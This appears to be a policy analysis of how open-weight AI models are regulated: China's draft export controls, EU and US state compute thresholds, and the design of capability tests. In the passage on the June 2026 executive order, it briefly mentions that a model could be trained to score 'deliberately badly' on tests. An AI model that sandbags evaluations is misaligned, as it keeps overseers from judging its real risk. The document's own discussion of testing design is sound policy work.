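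Compute limits may also encourage openness, since a company that cannot serve every user itself can still gain influence by publishing weights, as Kyle Chan told Scientific American. Chip controls could then make Chinese models weaker but more open. Someone mainly worried about Chinese military power might accept that tradeoff, but someone worried about criminals downloading capable models has less reason to. Chip controls also would not keep criminals from downloading Ergo or Mistral Large 4, whose developers can buy American chips.

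K3 is a poor test of whether restricting chips and distillation works. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot needed American chips and outputs from American models, and stricter controls might have delayed the release. If Moonshot instead reached near-frontier performance mostly through its own engineering, as it claims, action on distillation would have achieved little. Chip controls might still have mattered, but before November they did not prevent companies from renting chips abroad, so K3 is not evidence of what stricter controls would do.

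### American developers also train on Chinese outputs

Distillation between American and Chinese developers goes in both directions. Thinking Machines pre-trained Inkling independently but used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 early in post-training. Sequoia argues that the company could legally learn from Kimi, while OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit equivalent use of GPT or Claude. If Chinese developers learn from American models without permission, some American capability may be returning to the United States through Chinese open weights.

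China's Commerce Ministry uses the practice to accuse Washington of a double standard. The comparison is weak when a developer has published weights on terms that allow this use, because the American company breaks no agreement. But it does show that the US government cannot object to distillation in general, only to fraudulent accounts, broken terms of service, or the transfer of particular dangerous capabilities.

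Effective action against Chinese distillation could also slow American open-weight developers, because they would have weaker Chinese models to learn from. Like Hedlin, Sequoia wants closed American laboratories to sell training rights. Its proposal would offer them to verified companies in the United States and allied countries. The laboratories could limit buyers to models behind the frontier and exclude the most sensitive biological and cyber capabilities. But if buyers could publish the weights of the models they trained, Chinese developers could download those models and train on them without using fraudulent accounts.

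## How China treats the release of its own models

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, and the Chinese government could stop them from doing so. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on the country's most advanced AI models. Under the draft, publishing such a model's weights would count as an export, but the developer would automatically receive a licence. Beijing still favours release, though the draft would make it easier to restrict releases later.

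### Why officials and companies favour release

The main reason for publishing weights is a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China has only 5% as much as the United States, which puts it two years behind (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). In 2025 the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion. Publishing weights eases the shortage, because developers elsewhere improve the model and run it on their own hardware.

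Published weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia is hard to replace partly because so much AI software depends on CUDA, its programming platform. When a popular model's weights are public, Huawei and other chipmakers can adapt their products to it directly. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that this takes a lot of engineering time. The Chinese chips are also weaker, and Liang estimates that it takes four from Huawei to match one from Nvidia.

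Companies also publish weights to win trust abroad. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 and changed its mind after DeepSeek released R1. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API".

In China, government offices, banks and the military want models they can run offline on sensitive data. The legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, whom Cheung and Wang cite, see three problems with a foreign closed model: data leaves the country, nobody can inspect the model, and its owner can cut off service. A Chinese closed model solves the first two problems, but its owner can still cut off service.

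However, a developer could give Huawei or a ministry a private copy of the weights. Beijing could therefore restrict public release and still support domestic chips and offline use. But it would lose the help of foreign developers and much of the trust of foreign customers.

China would also lose some influence. Zhang argues that countries using Chinese models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it", a prediction that wide use of Qwen does not yet confirm. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) argue in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* that there is also a competitive motive, because free models undermine the revenue of closed American laboratories.

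Chinese companies disagree about whether releasing open models is profitable. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sells Qwen 3 Max only through its API. In January, Chinese media described a dispute inside Alibaba between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who cared more about API revenue. More companies could close their best models for commercial reasons, even without a government order.

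### Security worries and proposals for tiers

Chinese scholars also worry that a release cannot be undone. Huang Li, whose research is part of a major state-funded project, wants a negative list of models that developers may not publish. The list would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

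The second criterion is very broad. Every strong coding model can find some software flaws, so a literal reading would bar Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 along with specialised hacking tools. A workable list would need a threshold for how good a model can be at finding flaws before it is barred.

Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers in May, at a roundtable that the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court convened:

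- **Basic and general-purpose technology.** Developers would file information with a regulator.
- **Strategic and frontier technology.** Developers would face export controls and a security assessment.
- **Core technology that bears on national security.** Developers would in principle not publish it, or would open it only within a strictly controlled group.

K3 would probably fall into the middle tier. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining this kind of tiering to a general audience, which suggests some official sympathy for the idea.

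A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little for China's security, because most people lack the computing power to run them at a dangerous scale, and the United States, which has it, already has stronger models. This seems right for very large operations, but a criminal group can rent chips and might need only one successful intrusion.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to restrict releases, since identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to organise online in China. Webster finds a cyber threat to Chinese interests a more plausible reason. Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy, similarly told Shen (2026) that China may find models with risks like those of Anthropic's Mythos too dangerous to release, especially with open weights.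 But Webster also points out that Beijing can stop a release, so officials evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 an unacceptable risk.

### From the July meetings to the October draft

Before K3 appeared, Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to a July 7 Reuters report cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The talks may have covered both closed and open weights, according to Stratfor's *China* (2026), and the options went as far as barring public release. Officials also raised the idea of making the leakage or theft of AI technology a national security offence.

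On July 17, the day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports. Webster doesn't read the speech as a commitment to open weights, as some observers did, because Xi's next point called for security and controllability, and he ended with a call to guard against loss of control. The Commerce Ministry was still consulting AI and chip companies about tighter export controls, according to a July 21 Financial Times report cited in Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

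On October 16 the commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. Officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026, according to 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, so K3 cannot have been the original reason for it. Lawyers who took part in the discussions said the AI entries kept changing as the industry developed, so K3 could have influenced later versions.

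The sale of Manus, a Chinese-built AI agent, seems to have mattered more. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and Meta announced in December that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the deal in April 2026. In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from the magazine South Wind Window, 荣 (2026) writes that the case played an important role in the new policy. The worry in that case was that China would lose ownership of its technology, rather than that criminals would misuse a model. Cui Fan, a trade professor, similarly said in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that updating the catalogue helps prevent others from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technologies.

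### What the draft would prohibit and restrict

A company may not export a prohibited technology at all, but it can apply for a licence to export a restricted one. The main AI entries, as 荣 and 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) report them, are:

| Area | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Models trained on "important data" and then offered as a service; the core technology of models that meet one of three tests of scale or rank |
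| Agents | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents above set performance levels, such as reliably planning a task of 20 or more steps |
| Cyber tools | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws |
| Chips and computing clusters | None | AI chip design; high-speed links for large clusters |

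"Core data" is China's legal term for the information most important to national security and the economy, and "important data" is the tier below. The data entries apply to models of any size, so they could cover a small model trained on sensitive government records.

The three tests for a large model's core technology are alternatives, and meeting any one of them is enough:

- training compute of at least 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP)
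- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place among the world's ten most capable models.

Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 meet the size test. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but meets the ranking test.

K3 probably falls short of the compute test. A common estimate of training compute, in operations, is six times the number of parameters active for each token times the number of training tokens. With 104 billion active parameters and an assumed 20 trillion tokens, K3's pre-training would have used about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly an eighth of the threshold. The size and ranking tests therefore matter more for efficient Chinese models. The ranking test is hard to plan around because the reported wording doesn't specify which leaderboard applies, and a model could leave the top ten whenever competitors overtake it.

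The entries on cyber tools could matter most for open weights. If officials applied the ban on malicious-code technology to any general model that can write and rewrite attack programs, it would work much like Huang's negative list. But if they applied it only to purpose-built tools, developers could still publish general models with similar abilities.

Foreign customers could keep using restricted models through APIs, websites, apps and online software services, because the Commerce Ministry does not count these as exporting the model. Lightweight versions that run on a user's own device are also outside the controls. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, though a company using its own overseas cloud could get easier terms, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The large-model entries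 would therefore control who holds the technology, but would not stop a foreign hacker from using a Chinese model through an API.

### Publication as a licensed export

Publishing a restricted model's weights for the first time would count as an export. The Commerce Ministry includes open-source release among the technology exports that qualify for automatic licences (财新网, *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术*, 2026; China Daily, *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports*, 2026), and says companies could generally export as soon as they report. The draft would not cover technology already in the public domain. K3's published weights would therefore need no licence, but the weights of a successor above one of the thresholds would.

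An automatic licence is much weaker than the security assessment in Chen's middle tier. In its explanation, the ministry does not mention testing a model's capabilities before release. However, once every large release needs a licence, officials could delay or refuse licences by narrowing the automatic procedure, without creating a new system of control. The procedure presumably would not apply to models in the prohibited category, since companies cannot get licences for them.

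A temporary registration requirement took effect on October 16 and lasts until China's revised catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports comes into force. 商务部、科技部's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026) requires companies to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can also require registration in other cases. Companies must report the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value.

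This list does not explicitly include publication, and a form with a field for the recipient suits a sale better than a file anyone can download. But an open licence does allow people abroad to use the technology. 玉渊谭天 reported that by October 22, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good test of whether the registration duty slowed releases, because Moonshot launched it a week after the announcement and, like K3, it has more than 2 trillion parameters. Its weights were available within 13 days, compared with 11 for K3, so registration caused little or no delay. GLM-5.3 is less useful evidence because accounts of its release date differ. One says its weights came out on August 28, seven weeks before the draft, but EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) presented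 them as newly public on October 22.

K3.1 Pro's weights came out before the comment period closed on November 15. The announcement gives no date for the final catalogue, which could be stricter about open release than the temporary duty has been.

### What a Chinese retreat would mean for other countries

*A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS, 2026) described the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open-weight models. Such a shift would affect many governments. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* draws on an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Fifty of them are language models, and 40 of those disclose how they were built. Seventeen were built from scratch, 19 on an existing open-weight model, and 4 using both approaches, so 23 of the 40 rely at least partly on someone else's weights. Some of those weights are probably American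 or European, so the number of projects that depend on Beijing's decisions is probably lower than 23.

The harm would come gradually, because governments could keep the models they already have. Suppose a ministry built a service on K3 in August 2026, when K3 was a few months behind the frontier. If Moonshot published no successors, the service would be more than a year behind by August 2027 unless the ministry changed models. It might still summarise documents well, but it would defend poorly against attackers with newer tools.

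The ministry could use a newer Chinese model through an API, which the October draft does not restrict, but it would lose offline use and protection against being cut off. A better option would be to rebuild the service on Amazon's Ergo or Mistral Large 4. The ministry would have to repeat its own training and testing, and would depend on American or French decisions about the next version.

Beijing could also keep supplying weights to selected countries. Its spokesperson promised easier technology exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese-led body that 29 countries joined as founding members in July. If China ended automatic licensing for open releases, membership might determine which countries get the next model. Lawfare compares dependence on Chinese AI with Ethiopia's dependence on a Chinese telecom supplier. Ethiopia needed years and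 a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power over an essential network. Governments that rely on open weights can avoid much of that trouble by keeping their own training data and testing a replacement before they need one.

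## Which models a rule should cover

China's draft export catalogue would identify large models by training compute, parameter count or world ranking, and each test gives a different list. Anyone who writes a rule on open weights faces the same choice. A badly chosen test can burden a university's harmless model and miss one that helps criminals hack into banks.

Governments and companies use or propose six criteria: training compute, parameter count, tested capability, distance from the frontier, number of users and the developer's size. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, suggests a way to compare them. It requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple that judgement is, and whether outsiders can verify it (text reproduced in the legal archive AGORA's *California SB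 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Training compute meets those standards fairly well and tested capability meets them badly, but only capability tests come close to measuring danger. It is therefore reasonable to use compute to choose which models to examine, but a high compute figure is a poor reason to stop a release.

### Estimating training compute

Developers have to plan and pay for their computing power, so they know a model's approximate training compute before training starts. The usual estimate is:

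C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more, for a total of about six.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, uses all its 405 billion parameters for every token. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the threshold of 10^26 in California and New York.

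The formula gives a very different result for a sparse model, which activates only a small part of its network for each token. The table compares Llama with Kimi K3 and two hypothetical models of K3's total size.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token (N) | Training tokens (D) | Compute (C) | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | At least 2 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | yes | no | no |
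| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 20 trillion (assumed) | 1.2 × 10^25 | yes | no | yes |
| Hypothetical sparser model | 2.8 trillion | 50 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | yes | no | yes |
| Hypothetical dense model | 2.8 trillion | 2.8 trillion | 20 trillion | 3.4 × 10^26 | yes | yes | yes |

If the assumed token count is right, K3 took about a third as much pre-training compute as Llama 3.1 405B, a much weaker model that came out two years earlier.

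Outsiders can count the parameters in a model's published file, but they have to assume how many tokens it was trained on. That assumption hardly matters for the American state laws, because K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations. It matters a lot in Europe, because K3 passes 10^25 operations at about 16 trillion tokens.

The other way to estimate compute is to multiply the number of chips by the training time and the speed each chip sustained. Mistral used 4,000 Nvidia processors for roughly two months to train Large 4. If each sustained between 4 × 10^14 and 10^15 operations per second, which is also an assumption, the total was between about 0.8 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25. The EU's threshold falls within that range, so even a fairly detailed public account of the training is not enough to show whether Large 4 exceeds it.

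### The lines in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The developer of a model above this threshold can argue that the model's actual capabilities pose no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

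The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some of the duties in Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and appointing a representative in the EU, but only if the model poses no systemic risk (Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*). To qualify, the developer must use a free and open-source licence, make no money from the model, and publish its parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it (CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*). Providers of systemic-risk models, including open-source ones, must notify the Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure (the European Commission's *General FAQ*).

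K3 probably does not benefit from this exemption. If its training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP, Moonshot can use the exemption only if it successfully contests the presumption. If the compute was below that threshold, the licence is still a problem, because large hosts must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before they can sell access.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, six days after Moonshot published K3's weights. Developers of models on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. The 2027 deadline would apply to Llama 3.1 405B.

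California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these models must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments.

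SB 53's definition of a frontier model makes no exception for open weights. The law also defines deployment to include making a model available for "use, modification, copying", so publishing weights counts as deployment.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's **RAISE Act** in December 2025 and amendments to it on March 27, 2026. The amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027 and uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended Act exempts only academic research at New York universities and the state's Empire AI research programme (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). DWT warns that the Trump administration could challenge both state laws.

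In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Published weights were exempt, as were closed models that took less training compute than the most advanced published model, according to National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the rule, reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than one they could download. The bureau did not believe that any existing model met the criteria, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025).

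The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A year later, the rule was still legally in effect, according to a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). Gayed (2026) reports in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that the formal repeal came with the November 2026 changes to chip controls.

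| Rule | Models covered | Treatment of open weights | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP; Commission can designate others | No exemption | In force; Commission can enforce since August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, other duties | General-purpose models | Partial exemption for qualifying open-source models | In force; Commission can enforce since August 2, 2026 |
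| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | No exemption | In effect since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same lines as California | No exemption | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | Closed models from 10^26 FLOP | Published weights exempt | Unenforced from May 2025; since repealed |

The two state laws treat open and closed models alike on paper, but by the estimate above, neither covers K3.

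### Why compute is a weakening measure

Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, can make the student more capable than its own training compute suggests, because that figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. A student trained with 10^25 operations could therefore have skills that its teacher needed 10^26 or more to develop.

New York's original RAISE bill, as the State Senate published it, covered frontier models and any model distilled from one. The version Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 covered distilled models only if their compute cost exceeded $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The March amendments, which aligned the Act with California's law, removed the distillation clause.

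A distillation clause would close a gap but would be hard to apply. If Claude Fable 5 met New York's definition of a frontier model, the clause could have covered K3, provided the state could show that Moonshot had trained K3 on Fable 5's outputs, which the public evidence does not establish. Thinking Machines openly used Kimi outputs to train Inkling, but the clause could have covered Inkling only if the Kimi model itself met the definition. The clause would have been easiest to enforce against companies that disclose training on another model's outputs.

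Another problem is that outsiders can't easily count training done after the main run. California and New York include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. That is sensible, because developers could otherwise leave out the stage that makes a model into a capable agent. But outsiders have little to go on except 6ND with pre-training tokens, which omits this stage. Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the world's strongest models, is probably below the threshold too. On the assumed figures, Moonshot would have had to use about seven times K3's entire pre-training compute on the last stage of training to bring the total to 10^26.

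With open weights, different companies can also carry out different parts of the training. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The finished model has taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is above SB 53's threshold of 10^26. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used enough computing power to pass that threshold, so on a literal reading neither company seems to qualify. A court might count the original run towards the second company's total, since the definition of a frontier model includes it. On that reading, though, a start-up that lightly fine-tuned a very large open model could become a frontier developer.

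Under EU rules, a company that modifies a general-purpose model may count as its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, CADE reports. For K3, that is about 4.2 × 10^24 operations, or about four months of work for a thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed. Nearly everyone who adapts K3 therefore falls below the threshold. This includes anyone who uses much less training to remove the model's refusals, though doing so may change the risk more than months of general improvement would.

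Finally, users can get more out of a finished model by using more compute to run it, either letting it reason for longer or having it try the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that finds a working attack in 2% of attempts has a 64% chance of finding at least one in 50 attempts and a 98% chance in 200.

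Making repeated attempts at a task can raise a model's success rate without changing its training compute. This works well when success is easy to check, as it often is with software flaws. It is also cheap. If an attempt used 100,000 output tokens at the $15 per million that Moonshot charges for K3, 200 attempts would cost about $300. Repeated attempts at the same flaw are not really independent, so they would help less than independent attempts would. Still, the developer of a closed model can notice and block someone making 200 attempts at an attack, while a user running open weights can make as many as the hardware allows.

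### Parameter count

Parameter count is the easiest criterion to verify, since anyone with the weights can count them, and developers choose it before training. The case for using it is that larger models are often more capable. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) calls size an imperfect measure of capability and risk but a useful proxy when the differences are large. It reports that some of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were about 400 times as large as others, and argues that a single set of rules for "open-weight models" makes little sense across that range.

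Size is much less useful for telling near-frontier models apart. A threshold of 2 trillion parameters, as in China's draft, would cover Kimi K3.1 Pro but exempt Mistral Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo, even though Ergo scores about the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro on Amazon's coding tests. A developer could avoid the rule by training a model with 1.9 trillion parameters and using more of them for each token.

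Parameter count also overstates the capability of sparse models, while training compute understates it. Parameter count includes experts that are inactive for most tokens, so a model trained with little compute can look very large. Training compute leaves out the inactive experts, even though they store knowledge the model can use. A regulator could use either measure to decide which models to examine more closely, but if the two disagree, only testing the model can show which was more accurate.

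### Users and company size

Counting users makes sense for harms that grow with a model's reach. A model that gives misleading answers about history or writes insecure code does more harm with 50 million users than with 50. The EU lets the Commission consider several measures of scale and impact when deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* begins with parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and compute. The annex, as the EU adopted it in 2024, also includes registered users, and presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there.

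The number of registered users is a poor measure for deciding which open-weight models a rule should cover. Someone who downloads Moonshot's K3 and runs it privately does not register with the company. Downloads are a weak substitute because one person may download a file repeatedly, while a host may download it once and serve a million people. The number of users also becomes known only after release, when nobody can recall the weights. It hardly matters for the worst misuse, since it takes only one capable group of users to build a biological weapon.

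Lawmakers use company size mainly to decide who can afford to comply. SB 53 states that the legislature wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. New York's law imposes duties on developers below the $500 million revenue line too, but only those above it face its penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Revenue is an especially poor measure of an open-weight developer's size. A company that publishes its weights lets others sell access to the model, so its own sales may stay small while the model spreads around the world. New York's first version instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute, A&O Shearman reports. That threshold would cover a company that had trained expensive models but earned little from them.

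A spending test also has a weakness, because it favours efficient developers regardless of how capable their models are. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million. The figure leaves out earlier experiments, and a regulator would have to decide which of them to include.

Company size can reasonably determine how much paperwork a developer must complete or whether the government pays for its tests, but it should not determine whether a dangerous model needs testing. SB 53 comes close to this position in its findings, which say that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be needed.

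### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold applies a rule to any model that can do a specified dangerous thing. Dario Amodei's proposal for Anthropic would cover all "sufficiently capable" models, but it does not specify a test or score. To turn that phrase into law, a government has to decide who tests the model, how hard they try to bring out its abilities, and which result triggers a duty.

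SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model could pose catastrophic risk, but it does not set those thresholds. Two companies can therefore reach opposite decisions about equally capable models. Özcan and colleagues describe the same problem under voluntary rules, where one company may consider a model too dangerous to publish and another may publish a similar one with minimal evaluation. When they wrote in July 2025, Meta had recently released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Mistral had published only a framework for moderating inputs, with no further capability testing.

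Under the US executive order of June 2026, the government uses a classified test of cyber capability to decide which models to cover. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to score well, or deliberately badly, on known questions. However, developers cannot tell in advance whether the order will cover their model, and outsiders cannot check the decision. A government could reduce this problem by publishing the skills it tests and the score that determines coverage while keeping the individual tasks secret.

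Developers will have to run the first tests because only they have the model during training. A government could require them to follow a published procedure and then repeat the tests itself on every model that comes close to the trigger. Training compute would be useful for deciding which developers must run the first tests. The compute threshold should be low, perhaps 10^25 floating-point operations or less, since a developer whose model did badly on every dangerous task would have no further obligations.

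The procedure would also have to specify how much effort testers put in. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts looks harmless if testers give it one try at each task and dangerous if they give it 200. A score therefore means little without the number of attempts, the tools the model could use, the time limit, and whether testers had removed its refusals. For an open-weight model, testers should put in about as much effort as a serious attacker could over the following year or two, because people will still be running the same weights then, with better tools. For a closed model, they could assume tighter limits, as long as the developer enforced them.

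Choosing the score itself is harder, partly because test results are imprecise. Suppose a rule covered any model that passed at least half of UK AISI's 70 tests of narrow cyber skills, and a model passed exactly 35. If the tests were a random sample of the relevant skills, the 95% margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. The model's true pass rate could plausibly be between 38% and 62%, so the result would not show whether the rule should cover it.

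A sensible rule would use at least two thresholds. A model that crossed the lower one would undergo longer and more realistic tests, such as those on the simulated networks that UK AISI also uses. If it crossed the higher one in those tests, the developer would face the rule's main duty, for example to withhold the weights until it had reduced the risk. Özcan and colleagues favour a similar approach, in which a developer would open a model further only as it showed it could do so safely.

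A model can also have a low average score and still be dangerous. It might fail 60 routine tasks but pass the ten that are enough to take over a bank's network. The trigger should therefore depend on whether the model can complete a dangerous task from start to finish, or on how much it helps a person who could not otherwise do the task. The second test measures marginal risk most directly, but it needs human volunteers and takes longer.

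State law already describes some dangerous abilities. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define catastrophic risk to include "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Both also cover cyberattacks, but only those a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal who directed an open-weight model through each stage of a break-in would seem to fall outside that wording. This is a serious gap for open-weight models, since the misuse people most often fear is a person using the model as a tool. Lawmakers who turn these definitions into capability thresholds should count help given to human attackers as well as attacks a model carries out alone.

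### Fixed and moving lines

For any of these measures, lawmakers can set a fixed threshold, such as a score or an amount of compute, that stays the same until they change it. They can also let the threshold move with the frontier, so that the rule covers, for example, the ten best models or those within a few months of the frontier.

On a hypothetical scale, models become seriously useful to attackers at 100 points. The frontier reaches 100 in January 2027 and rises ten points a year. The best open model is six months behind the frontier, and a start-up's small, cheap model is two years behind. The table shows which models a rule would cover with a fixed threshold of 100 points and with a moving threshold three points below the frontier.

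| January | Frontier model | Best open model | Start-up's model | Fixed line covers | Moving line covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 100 | 95 | 80 | Frontier model | Frontier model |
| 2028 | 110 | 105 | 90 | Frontier and open models | Frontier model |
| 2029 | 120 | 115 | 100 | All three | Frontier model |

A line fixed at 100 points covers more models every year. By 2029 it includes one that a small company can afford to train, and testers have far more work. Lawmakers would face pressure to raise the line even if models that score 100 were still just as dangerous.

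A testing threshold that rises with the frontier keeps the workload manageable, but it would exempt nearly all open models for as long as they trailed the best closed ones, even if the rule didn't distinguish between the two. In 2028, for example, anyone could download an open model more capable than the one that needed testing in 2027, and the rule would exempt it because better models exist.

The idea of a moving threshold has official support. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission described systemic-risk models as the most advanced "at that point in time" and expected the list to change. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update SB 53's definition so that it applies to models at the frontier. If the department recommended a threshold above 10^26 and the legislature agreed, open models like K3 would be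 even further from being covered.

The AI Diffusion Rule set an unusual compute threshold for controlling closed models, which rose with the training compute of the largest open model. If a company had published a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, American developers could have exported, without a licence, closed models trained with fewer operations. National Law Review mentions no condition on where the open model came from, so a large enough Chinese release could apparently have loosened US controls on American weights.

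The logic was sound for theft, but the rule measured a model's power by the number of operations used to train it. Llama 3.1 405B counts as about three times as powerful as K3 by that measure. A closed model more capable than any open one could have been exempt simply because an older, less efficient open model had used more compute.

The level of danger that a fixed compute line corresponds to also changes as training becomes more efficient. If developers repeated the 2.5-fold efficiency gain that Moonshot reports for K3 every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take 4 × 10^25 in 2027 and 6.4 × 10^24 in 2029, which is below even the EU's line. Meanwhile, companies with more chips would keep training models with no special dangers above the fixed line, so it would cover more and more models while still missing some dangerous ones.

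Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the article's thresholds when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Recital 111, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, adds that the Commission should supplement the compute threshold with measures of capability. Neither provision specifies whether the compute threshold should be raised or lowered. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it if the purpose is to cover all models above a constant level of danger, but larger training runs are a reason to raise it if the purpose is to cover only the few most advanced models. The Commission's choice will largely determine whether the Act keeps covering near-frontier open models.

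Both kinds of line are useful because they address different risks. A moving line suits dangers nobody has identified yet, which are most likely to appear first in the strongest models, while a fixed line suits dangers that testers have found and can measure. If testers found in 2027 that a closed model could help a novice make a virus more deadly, every later model with that ability would need the same scrutiny, including an open one ranked thirtieth in the world.

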